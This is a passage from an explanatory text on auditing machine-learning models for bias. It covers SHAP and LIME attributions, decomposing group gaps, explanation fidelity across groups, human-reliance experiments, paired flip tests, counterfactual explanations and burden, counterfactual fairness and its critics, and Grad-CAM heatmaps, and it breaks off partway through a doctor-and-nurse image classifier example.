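The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average from adding input i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

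Ten inputs can form 1,024 sets, and 30 can form more than a billion. Software therefore samples some of the sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. A version that keeps k of the n inputs has to get the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. With four inputs, a version that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25 and a version that keeps two gets 0.125. Versions with almost everything missing therefore count as much as versions with almost nothing missing, whereas LIME gives distant versions very little weight.

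Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that add up one number per input, and require three properties. The numbers plus a baseline must equal the model's output for the case. A missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input has at least as large an effect as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's number must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, so its numbers need not add up to the output, which makes it harder to use them to explain a gap in outputs.

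The theorem does not specify how to calculate v(S). As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem assumes a way of filling in the missing inputs, and that choice affects the scores. One option is to average over people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but they often approximate it by treating the inputs as independent, which means drawing the missing values from everyone in the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this second option as widely used.

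The difference matters most for proxies. Suppose a model scores engineers 1 and everyone else 0, ignoring sex. Half the people in the data are women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are engineers. For a woman who is an engineer, SHAP gives sex a score of 0 and occupation +0.50 if it draws missing values from everyone. If it draws them only from people who share her known values, learning her sex first lowers the expected output from 0.50 to 0.20, while learning it after her occupation changes nothing. Her sex therefore gets the average, −0.15, and her occupation gets +0.65. The first result correctly shows that the model doesn't use sex. The second reflects the link between sex and occupation, but someone could misread it as evidence that the model penalises women directly.

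The scores also depend on the people in the comparison data. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the score of an input as

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the input's weight and xᵢ is its value for the person. Suppose being a woman has a weight of −0.3. If half the comparison group are women, each woman gets −0.15 for her sex and each man gets +0.15. If a tenth are women, each woman gets −0.27 and each man +0.03. The difference between a woman and a man is 0.30 in both cases, so it is a safer basis for judging bias than either score alone.

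Ruggeri and colleagues interpreted the signs of individual scores more literally. LIME's scores for sex always pushed men towards the high-income prediction and women away from it. SHAP's scores also pushed every man towards high income, but pushed some women towards it and others away. The researchers concluded that the model was biased because it favoured men, not because it penalised women. That conclusion is too strong, because the same advantage for men could appear as a penalty for women if the comparison group were different.

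### From individual scores to a gap between groups

To look for bias against a group, auditors usually compute scores for many individuals and compare the averages for each group. Papanikou and colleagues tested averages of the signed scores and averages of their absolute values. On the Adult data, the signed averages showed that LIME's scores for sex were mostly negative for women. The average absolute values were almost the same for men and women, which on their own would suggest equal treatment.

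Suppose sex contributes +0.07 for every man and −0.07 for every woman. The average size is 0.07 for both groups, but the signed averages differ by 0.14. Signed averages can also mislead, because an input that helps half the women and hurts the other half by the same amount averages zero. An auditor needs the signed average to see who gains, and the average size or the full spread of scores to see when effects cancel out.

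SHAP scores allow a more exact comparison because they add up to the output. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it drops out when an auditor subtracts one group's average from another's:

average output in A − average output in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

Each term is the part of the gap that comes from one input. For example, a linear model might score job applicants on two inputs, a test result with a weight of 0.5 and a measure of unbroken employment with a weight of 0.3. Men average 0.2 more than women on the test and 0.5 more on unbroken employment. The test contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the gap and employment contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total gap is 0.25, and employment accounts for 60% of it despite having the smaller weight.

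The auditor needs to know each person's sex to compute the averages in this calculation, but the model doesn't have to use sex as an input. The calculation explains a gap in average scores. To explain a gap in the share of people invited, the auditor would have to apply SHAP to the final yes-or-no output instead, because a threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions.

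Unbroken employment accounts for 60% of the gap, but this does not show whether the gap is justified. The measure might predict good work, or it might mainly penalise people who have taken parental leave. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's documentation, illustrates this problem using simulated loans. It simulates 10,000 people whose true chance of default does not depend on sex, and a model predicts default from their job history, reported income, credit enquiries and late payments. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and SHAP traces the gap to reported income. The result would look the same if women really did earn less. A bank therefore cannot use SHAP to distinguish a recording error, which it should correct, from a real difference in risk, which leaves it with a harder decision.

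Splitting the gap by input can uncover bias that a comparison of averages misses. In another run, the simulation under-records women's job histories, which makes them look riskier, and also under-records their defaults, which makes them look safer. The model learns the error in the default records through a made-up "brand X purchase score" that correlates with sex. The two errors roughly cancel, so men and women have about the same average risk score, but SHAP shows a large contribution in each direction. Women who have never shopped at brand X get a worse rating than they should. Without the purchase score or some other proxy for sex, the model could not learn the error in the default records.

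The SHAP documentation then adds sex as an input, only as a diagnostic. The part of the gap that came from the faulty default records moves from the purchase score to sex, while the part from job history does not move. In the simulation, this distinguishes bad labels from bad inputs. The test would be less conclusive with real data, because a genuine difference in default rates that the other inputs did not capture would also be attributed to sex.

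In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) add a statistical test of whether an input contributes significantly to a gap. On the Adult data, they attribute the gap between men and women to age, weekly hours and marital status. They also point out that two inputs can widen a gap in different ways. Income might raise the acceptance rate of both sexes but help men more, while marital status might help men and hurt women. Reducing the influence of income would then narrow the gap by lowering everyone's acceptance rate, while doing the same for marital status would raise women's. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by looking at each group's average as well as the difference.

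### LIME and SHAP on three sets of census data

Papanikou and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on the Adult data, which covers 48,842 people, and on 2023 census survey data for 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then explained predictions for 100 people per group in each outcome category, except in Louisiana, where they used 50.

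The table shows the results for sex. The LIME and SHAP rows give the average score for being male minus the average score for being female, among people the model predicted to be high earners.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions, men minus women | 16.5 points | 10.8 points | 25.6 points |
| LIME difference for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| SHAP difference for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
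| Gap after deleting sex | 15.2 points | 6.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Accuracy before and after deletion | 82%, 81% | 81%, 78% | 77%, 75% |

Both methods gave sex the most influence in Louisiana, where the gap in predictions was also largest. But on the Adult data, LIME's figure was more than nine times SHAP's. There is no independent record of how much sex actually contributed, so nobody can check directly which figure was right.

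When the researchers removed sex from the data and retrained the models, the gap fell by 1.3 points on the Adult data, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana. SHAP's figures put the three datasets in the same order, but by LIME's figures, sex mattered slightly more in the Adult data than in California. This is some evidence in favour of SHAP, but it covers only three datasets, and retraining changes the whole model.

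SHAP's low score for sex in the Adult data could still mislead an auditor who looked only at that score. Sex had little separate influence, yet the model predicted high incomes for men far more often than for women. The data also include an input called "relationship", with values such as "husband" and "wife", which give a model much of the same information as the sex field. After the sex field was deleted, relationship and marital status gained influence, and most of the gap remained. In the other datasets, inputs that correlated with sex also gained influence.

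The results for race were even less reassuring. On the Adult data, the model predicted high incomes for white people more often than for Black people, by 9.9 points. LIME's difference for race was only 0.002. SHAP's was −0.092, which suggested that being Black raised the score. Deleting race slightly widened the gap, to 10.2 points. In Louisiana, where both methods showed that race favoured white people, deleting race cut the gap from 26.1 to 15.5 points.

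Papanikou and colleagues also used a tool called DiCE to generate counterfactual explanations. It looked for small changes to a person's data that would turn a low-income prediction into a high-income one. These changes included the recorded sex more often for women than for men, by 43 percentage points on the Adult data, 10 in California and 16 in Louisiana. The changes were also larger for women and Black people in most comparisons. On the Adult data, the average distance was 5.1 for women versus 3.9 for men, and 5.6 for Black people versus 4.1 for white people.

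To check the rankings, the researchers replaced inputs with their average values, starting with the ones each method had ranked highest. The predicted probability fell faster than when they replaced inputs in random order, so the methods had identified inputs that the model used. This check does not confirm the size or sign of any particular score. Further tests with a different type of model, and with the COMPAS data, led to broadly similar conclusions.

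Group averages are also unreliable for judging individual decisions. Ruggeri and colleagues switched the recorded sex in each Adult case, along with "wife" or "husband" where it applied, and 386 predictions changed. Unusually large SHAP scores for weekly hours identified some of these cases, but LIME's scores did not help. When they balanced the training data so that men and women had the same share of high earners, the number of changed predictions rose to 1,486. An auditor who can switch these values and rerun the classifier has little reason to infer the effect from SHAP or LIME scores.

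### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

A simple model such as LIME's only approximates the classifier, and the approximation can be better for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets, covering income, passing the American bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They used two types of classifier and four explanation methods, including local methods, which explain one prediction at a time, and global methods, which fit a single simple model to everyone. One of their measures of fidelity was how often the simple model gave the same answer as the classifier.

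Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average. Explanations can therefore be much less reliable for a minority even when average fidelity is high. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggest that this happens partly because minority groups often have few similar cases in the data, which makes it harder for LIME and SHAP to approximate the model's behaviour around them.

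Balagopalan and colleagues proved that such errors can distort a fairness audit. Let B be the original model, E the simple model that imitates it, and the error for each person E's output minus B's. Then, for two groups,

gap in E − gap in B = average error in the first group − average error in the second

Suppose the original model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the simple model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. The simple model's average error is then 10 percentage points for women and zero for men. An auditor who studied only the simple model would find a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

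The errors in this formula can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. If the simple model wrongly approved and wrongly rejected equal numbers of women, its gap would be right, but its explanations for many women would be wrong. SHAP scores that add up exactly to the model's output have no error of this kind for the people they explain, but they can still divide that output among the inputs in a misleading way.

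Balagopalan and colleagues gave groups more equal weight when they fitted the simple models, which reduced the differences in fidelity in some cases but did not remove them. In a simulation, larger differences in fidelity led to larger differences between groups in how accurately people made decisions with the explanations. An auditor can avoid the most basic error by measuring the gap on the original model's decisions and using the simple model only to investigate the causes of the gap.

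### What an auditor can conclude from queries

Even exact scores for one person may reveal little about how a complicated model treats other people. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other cases more than the prediction alone does. They proved that SHAP explanations of decision trees are not informative in this sense if the trees can be arbitrarily large. A SHAP explanation has only one number per input, and large enough trees can produce the same numbers while classifying other people in many different ways.

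SHAP explanations do become informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow, meaning that it applies only a few tests to an input before reaching a decision. The paper has similar results for other types of explanation and extends them to audits that use any finite number of explanations. These theorems cover every possible model in a class, including very strange ones, so they do not show that SHAP fails on a typical credit model. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can help with exploring data or finding programming errors. For legal or safety purposes, they want further information alongside the explanations, such as evidence that the model is simple or stable.

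Popoola and Sheppard make a more general argument about fair process. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get loans, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this unequal treatment.

LIME and SHAP might expose such a difference, but according to Popoola and Sheppard they can never certify that there is none. A tool that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanations for two models that respond identically to all its queries, even if one of them uses unfair criteria on inputs it did not test. Researchers have also shown that someone who wants to mislead an auditor can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

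Popoola and Sheppard describe the limit as permanent, which is accurate as long as the auditor can only send queries and knows nothing else about the model. Under this limit, an auditor cannot prove that a model is fair but can still find good evidence of unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard consider simple scorecards, whose rules anyone can read, better suited to guaranteeing a fair process.

They also raise a problem that more queries would not solve. Each person appears in the data with one sex and one race, so an auditor cannot observe the same person with another. Changing only the sex field leaves the person's occupation and work history the same, although both might have been different if the person had been of the other sex. To decide which inputs should change, an auditor needs a theory of how sex affects them.

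### Whether people who see the scores judge more fairly

Organisations often show a model's recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Feature attributions could help if they led people to reject biased recommendations and accept sound ones. Experiments so far give little reason to expect this effect.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with help from a model's recommendations and explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced each recommendation. The explanations affected how fair participants thought the model was, and this perceived fairness was related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

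Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation if the highlighted words concerned gender than if they seemed relevant to the job. Their overrides were no more accurate as a result. Schoeffer and colleagues found that when the highlighted words seemed relevant, participants relied on the model in ways that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes. Reasonable-looking words in a biography can also be proxies for gender, so an absence of gendered words is weak evidence that a recommendation is fair.

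Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested proxies directly. They used loan records from the lending website Prosper, added a gender and a university to each applicant's profile, and trained models to be biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. Participants saw either the gender or the university, but not both. They reviewed ten applicants alongside the model's predictions and judged on a five-point scale whether each would repay on time. Some participants also saw how much each input raised or lowered the prediction.

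The explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used the university. With either type of bias, people who saw explanations were more likely to agree with the model's biased predictions, and their own decisions became less fair. Even participants who noticed the gender bias did not correct for it. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations also made decisions less fair. The effect persisted after participants stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

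These participants judged applicants one at a time, while a trained auditor compares averages for thousands of people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about loan officers or recruiters than about auditors. They suggest that showing recruiters feature attributions is a poor substitute for fixing the model.

Goyal and colleagues had more success when they gave participants facts about the model as a whole. Before a second set of ten applicants, they disclosed that the model did badly on demographic parity. They also told some participants who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with women. When the model used the university, participants were more likely to recognise the bias if they received both facts, or only some of this information along with explanations. After these disclosures, participants also predicted repayment more often for the disadvantaged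 group, which made their decisions fairer.

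## Auditing by changing the applicant's details

An auditor who can run a classifier can edit an application and see whether the decision changes. In a paired test, the auditor chooses the edit, such as changing "female" to "male". To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program takes a refused application and searches for the smallest edit that would reverse the decision. Paired tests are good at catching models that use sex or race directly. Counterfactual explanations can also reveal which other inputs lead to refusals more often for one group than another.

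### Paired tests

In paired tests, social scientists send employers matched job applications that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name, then compare how often employers reply. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many researchers regard these tests as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Employers are inconsistent, so one pair of replies proves little. An ordinary classifier, however, always gives the same output for the same application, so if two versions get different decisions, the edit must be the cause.

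Collier's test at St George's used a single applicant. With more applications, an auditor can run each one in a male and a female version and count the decisions that differ. If b applications succeed only as male and c succeed only as female, the test for a difference in direction is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond 1.96 either way would be unusual if both directions were equally likely. Suppose 60 of 2,000 decisions differ, 42 in favour of the male version and 18 in favour of the female one. Then z is 24/√60, or about 3.1, so the model favours men. If the 60 flips had split evenly, z would be zero, yet sex would still have decided 60 applications, so both counts are worth reporting.

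Choosing which details to edit is harder. If the auditor changes "female" to "male" but leaves "wife" in another field, the model receives a case unlike any in its training data. Ruggeri and colleagues avoided this in the census data by also changing "wife" to "husband". If the model has no sex field, the auditor has to edit a cue such as a first name or a women's college, as auditors of language models also do. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, so if the model's decision changes, race may not be the only reason.

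### Flips and direct discrimination

American courts have described employment discrimination in similar terms. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts how the computer scientist Judea Pearl used the judgment in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel to support a causal theory of discrimination. Under that judgment, the central question is whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way, with everything else unchanged.

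In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) connect flip tests to direct discrimination in European law. Someone refused a loan usually knows far less about the model than the bank does, so European law lets a claimant establish a presumption of discrimination, known as a prima facie case. The accused organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate or that its treatment was justified. State and colleagues treat a flip as prima facie evidence that calls for further investigation.

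One auditing tool holds every input fixed except one or two protected attributes, then checks whether any values of those attributes would reverse the decision. One audit used it on 1,000 people from the Adult census data. For a decision tree that applied up to five tests, changing sex alone reversed 12.0% of predictions, changing age alone reversed 9.5%, and changing race alone reversed none. For a tree limited to three tests, changing sex alone reversed none and changing age alone reversed 4.3%. The results therefore depend on the model and can't be treated as facts about the data.

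State and colleagues also examined a more complex model through a three-test decision tree that imitated it, matching its answers in 92.1% of cases. Changing sex reversed 6.9% of the tree's predictions, changing age reversed 5.1%, and allowing both to change reversed 13.2%. Since 6.9 and 5.1 add up to 12.0, at least 1.2% of people had predictions that reversed only when both changed. An audit that tested one attribute at a time would have missed them. These reversals occurred in the tree, but an auditor with access to the original model could check each one on that model.

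The percentages combine flips in both directions, so they do not show which group the models favoured. State and colleagues also note that their test does not cover proxies or indirect discrimination.

### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. To find one, a program looks for the case c that is closest to the applicant's case x and gets a different decision:

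minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where f is the classifier and d measures distance. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, solve this by imitating evolution. Their program generates random cases that get the opposite decision, keeps the ones closest to the applicant, alters some of their values at random, swaps values between others, and repeats the process. The distance combines the size of the changes in numerical inputs with the number of categories that change.

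The search needs limits if the applicant is to act on the result. In a test on diabetes records, an unrestricted search returned a change that lowered one person's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. Running the search once with race locked and once with race free to change can help an audit. Sharma and colleagues did this for people whom a model predicted to have low incomes. For one of them, the nearest favourable case was 1.59 away with race locked and 1.15 away with race free, so a different race would have made the better prediction easier to reach. For another, unlocking race made no difference.

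To compare groups, Sharma and colleagues average the distance over the members of each group. They call this the burden:

burden(g) = average of d(x, c*) over the people in group g

where c* is the nearest case with the other decision. On the Adult data, the burden was highest for Black people and for people whose race the census recorded as "Other". The model behind this result had a reported accuracy of 99.2%, far above the 82% that Papanikou and colleagues obtained on the same data, which is a reason not to put much weight on it.

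Another weakness of burden is that it can be lower for the group that is refused more often. Suppose a bank refuses 10 of 100 men, all at a distance of 4, and 40 of 100 women, 10 at a distance of 4 and 30 at a distance of 1. The men's burden is 4, but the women's is only 1.75 because the 30 women who were close to being accepted lower the average. *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals* (2022) partly addresses this by considering only people whom the model wrongly refuses, and reporting how common such refusals are as well as the distance.

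The distances can be unstable. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that the closest counterfactuals for two very similar people can differ considerably, and that restricting the search to plausible cases reduced these differences.

### Explicit and implicit bias

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) compare which inputs have to change rather than how far. They call a model explicitly biased against someone if it refuses that person but would accept them if only the protected attribute were changed. Implicit bias means that a neutral input puts the protected group at a substantial disadvantage. To look for implicit bias, they delete the protected attribute, retrain the model and follow these steps.

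1. Take everyone the new model refuses.
2. For each person, change one input at a time to a set of standard values, and record whether any of them reverses the refusal. The standard values are the ten-percent steps of a numerical input, or up to ten common categories.
3. For each input j, calculate the share of refused people in each group whose refusal changing j alone would reverse.
4. Subtract the unprotected group's share from the protected group's share.

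A large positive difference means that the input blocks the protected group more often.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who works part-time or has recently missed a payment. Sex is not an input. A hundred women and a hundred men apply.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 20 |
| Changing part-time work alone would reverse the refusal | 28 | 5 |
| Changing the missed payment alone would reverse it | 8 | 12 |
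| Both would have to change | 4 | 3 |

In a paired test of 200 applications, switching the applicant's sex changes no decisions, because the model never receives that information. Yet part-time work alone blocks 70% of the refused women and 25% of the refused men. Missed payments alone block 20% of the refused women and 60% of the refused men. The burden would not reveal the problem either, because it averages 1.10 for women and 1.15 for men if each change counts as a distance of 1.

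The bank now has a specific rule to defend, and its case will depend largely on whether part-time workers default more often than full-time workers with the same income.

An input can correlate strongly with sex without scoring highly in this method. Goethals and colleagues show this with ten imaginary pupils whose hobbies differ by sex. The model doesn't use hobby, but it marks pupils down for attending a particular school, which more of the girls attend. The method correctly identifies the school. A standard statistical adjustment for hobby would attribute the entire 20-point gap in predicted passes to hobby, even though it affected none of the predictions.

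Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow implausible changes. If every man in the data is tall and every woman short, a search limited to plausible cases would never find that a woman would have got the job if she were taller, which an auditor needs to know. Allowing implausible changes is sensible for detecting bias, though the results are useless as advice to the applicant.

### Results on five datasets

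Goethals and colleagues applied the method to random forests trained on five public datasets. The table's second column counts refused people in the test data whose prediction would become favourable if only the protected attribute changed. The last column gives the gap in favourable predictions, in percentage points, for three models: one with the protected attribute, one without it, and one without either the attribute or the input named in the third column.

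| Prediction | Flips of the protected attribute | Input that blocked the protected group more often | Gap for the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0, 17.1, 16.8 |
| Reoffending by young people in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, 0 locals | National group | 17.5, 11.9, 1.0 |
| Violent crime in a community | None | Share of children born to parents who never married | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
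| Above-average school grades | 3 boys, 0 girls | School | 4.3, 11.5, 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 45 non-white people, 3 white people | Law school entrance test | 15.9, 14.3, 7.5 |

The Catalan result is the clearest. The seven foreigners made up a quarter of the 28 people the model predicted would reoffend. After Goethals and colleagues deleted foreign status, the model could still use national group, which carries nearly the same information. Deleting that too almost closed the gap. The middle figure should be treated with caution because the favourable rates printed beside it, 81.2% and 75.2%, are only 6.0 points apart.

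The school results show why an auditor needs both tests. All three flips showed bias against boys, although three is too few to establish much. Yet the model predicted good grades less often for girls than for boys, even though the girls' real grades were higher on average. More of the girls attended a school with lower average grades, which lowered the model's predictions for them. Removing sex from the inputs made the gap much wider, because the model could no longer use the fact that girls did better than boys within each school.

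Goethals and colleagues changed the gender only of people the model had refused, so the counts of 13 and 1 leave out any man with a favourable prediction who would have lost it as a woman. The counts also depend on how many people in each group the model refused, so the z formula for a full paired test does not apply to them.

Testing one input at a time can also miss people who are far from approval. In the bar exam data, changing almost any single input reversed refusals more often for white people, because the white people whom the model refused were closer to the threshold. In the COMPAS data on young defendants, this was true of every input, so no input stood out as blocking Black defendants. The burden would help in such cases because it measures how far people are from the threshold.

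The method cannot determine whether using an input is justified. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders propose that independent auditors look for the patterns and courts decide whether they are justified. In *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, Lenders and Calders (2023) report from interview studies that auditors often don't know people's sex or race, which may make the patterns difficult to find.

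### Counterfactual fairness

As Popoola and Sheppard noted, switching the sex field doesn't change the applicant's work history, which might also have been different if the applicant had been of another sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) built a definition of fairness around this idea in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would be the same if that person had belonged to another group, including everything that would have changed as a result. Despite the similar name, a counterfactual explanation describes only how the model responds to different inputs, not how the person's life would have differed.

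Formally, for a person with protected attribute a and other inputs x, the definition requires

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′. To calculate it, the auditor needs a causal model: a set of equations for how the attribute affects the other inputs, with a term U for everything else about the person.

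Suppose weekly hours equal 40 + U for men and 30 + U for women, and a bank lends to anyone who works at least 35. For a woman who works 32 hours, an auditor first infers that U is 2. The auditor then changes her sex in the equations, keeps U at 2, and recalculates her hours and the prediction. As a man, she would work 42 hours and get the loan. The bank's rule is unfair by this definition, although a paired test would find no difference. A rule based on U would treat her like a man who works 42 hours. The bank might reply that people repay loans from what they actually earn. Some versions of the definition allow for this by permitting certain effects of the attribute and forbidding others.

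Leaving out the protected attribute can make a model less fair in this sense. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. One racial group also prefers red cars but does not drive more aggressively, so its members are overcharged. If the insurer's linear model includes race, it can separate the two reasons for choosing red, and its predictions become counterfactually fair.

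Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex influenced both entrance test scores and earlier grades, so a fair model could not use any of the observed inputs directly. One of their fair models inferred a hidden quantity they called knowledge. The other used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical error was 0.873 for an ordinary model with every input, 0.894 for an ordinary model without race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge model, and 0.918 for the other fair model. When they simulated the same students with a different race, the predictions of both ordinary models changed. But the simulation used their own equations about knowledge, so the result depends on how accurate those equations are.

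No experiment can fully check the loan equations, which assume that a person's U would be the same whether they were a man or a woman. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that an equation in which U changes with the attribute can fit the same data, including data from experiments, and still lead to different conclusions about fairness. Silva uses this to refute a claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If a bank scores each applicant by their rank within their own sex, men and women get the same spread of scores. The rule is counterfactually fair only if each woman would have had the same rank among men, which is an extra assumption.

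*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) adds that a common type of causal model often cannot represent the correct counterfactuals. Goethals and colleagues note that discrimination law in several countries does not require the protected attribute to be a cause of the decision, so a model could be counterfactually fair and still break the law.

Some auditors therefore match real people instead. FlipTest, which Goethals and colleagues describe, pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then examines the pairs in which the two people get different decisions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants on merit. Matching avoids causal equations, but someone still has to decide which differences count as merit.

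### Whether anyone can switch race or sex

Some critics think this kind of audit is based on a mistake. One objection is that a cause must be something a person could in principle change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this view through a long tradition in statistics of rejecting race and gender as causes because no experimenter can assign them to people.

Another objection concerns what race and sex are. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, argues that social relations and meanings make up the category of sex rather than simply resulting from it. Going to a women's college, for example, might be part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. If so, there is no otherwise identical male applicant for the auditor to imagine, and a diagram with an arrow from sex to college wrongly shows college as merely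 an effect of sex.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) applies the argument to law. Discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it. To recognise discrimination, a court needs an account of what the racial categories mean in that society and a moral view of what is fair, and measuring an effect of race provides neither.

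The most common reply is that paired tests change the perception of race, not race itself, since a researcher can change the name an employer sees. Critics answer that perception captures only part of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the usual practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it and then equating that effect with disparate treatment. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) cites Sen and Wasow, who treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which could in theory change separately.

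Kusner and colleagues defend the broader use of race and sex as causes. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They also think that denying race can be a cause is counterproductive. Silva more bluntly calls the objection based on race's complexity an "old favorite zombie".

The objection is much stronger against counterfactual fairness than against a simple flip test. Counterfactual fairness depends on a claim about how someone's life would have gone if their sex had been different, and the critics are right that this claim may have no clear meaning. A flip test only changes an input to a program. If editing the sex field reverses a refusal, the program's decision depends on that field, whatever sex turns out to be. A lack of flips is harder to interpret, because the edit leaves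 the college, the career break and the part-time job unchanged. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, those details may be part of what the model is evaluating when the applicant is a woman.

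## Auditing image classifiers with heatmaps and concept scores

Auditors cannot test an image classifier by switching a sex field, because a photograph does not have one. The hair, face and clothes that a classifier could use to infer someone's sex are in the same grid of pixels as the uniform or stethoscope it should use. Auditors have therefore relied mostly on heatmaps of the photograph and on scores for concepts such as "woman". Both methods can show that a model relies on gender, but when researchers tested them on models with a known amount of bias, neither reliably indicated how much there was.

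### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks pass a picture through layers, each of which produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A feature map records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the picture. The pattern may be an edge or a colour in early layers, and part of an object, such as a collar, in later ones. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful parts and still record where those parts are.

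Let y be the model's score for a class such as "nurse", before the model converts it to a probability, and let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z positions of a map, which gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the maps using these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

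heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

For example, a network might have only two maps, one for long hair and one for stethoscopes. In one photograph, the hair map is 3 at the head and 0 at the chest, while the stethoscope map is 0 at the head and 2 at the chest. The weights for "nurse" are 0.5 for hair and −0.2 for stethoscopes. The weighted sum is therefore 1.5 at the head and −0.4 at the chest, but the heatmap shows negative sums as zero. An auditor would see only the head highlighted, although the stethoscope counted against "nurse". A second heatmap, for "doctor", might reveal that.

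The heatmap is also coarse. For VGG-16, the network in the experiment below, it is a 14-by-14 grid that the software stretches over the photograph, so a bright patch on someone's head could correspond to hair, skin, glasses or a cap.

To test how faithfully Grad-CAM heatmaps reflect the model, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in 2,510 images and measured how much the model's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmaps was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This agreement was weak, though stronger than that of three earlier methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

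### The doctor and nurse experiment

The same paper has the best-known example of a heatmap exposing gender bias. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 model that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from a popular image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but scored only 82% on the test set.

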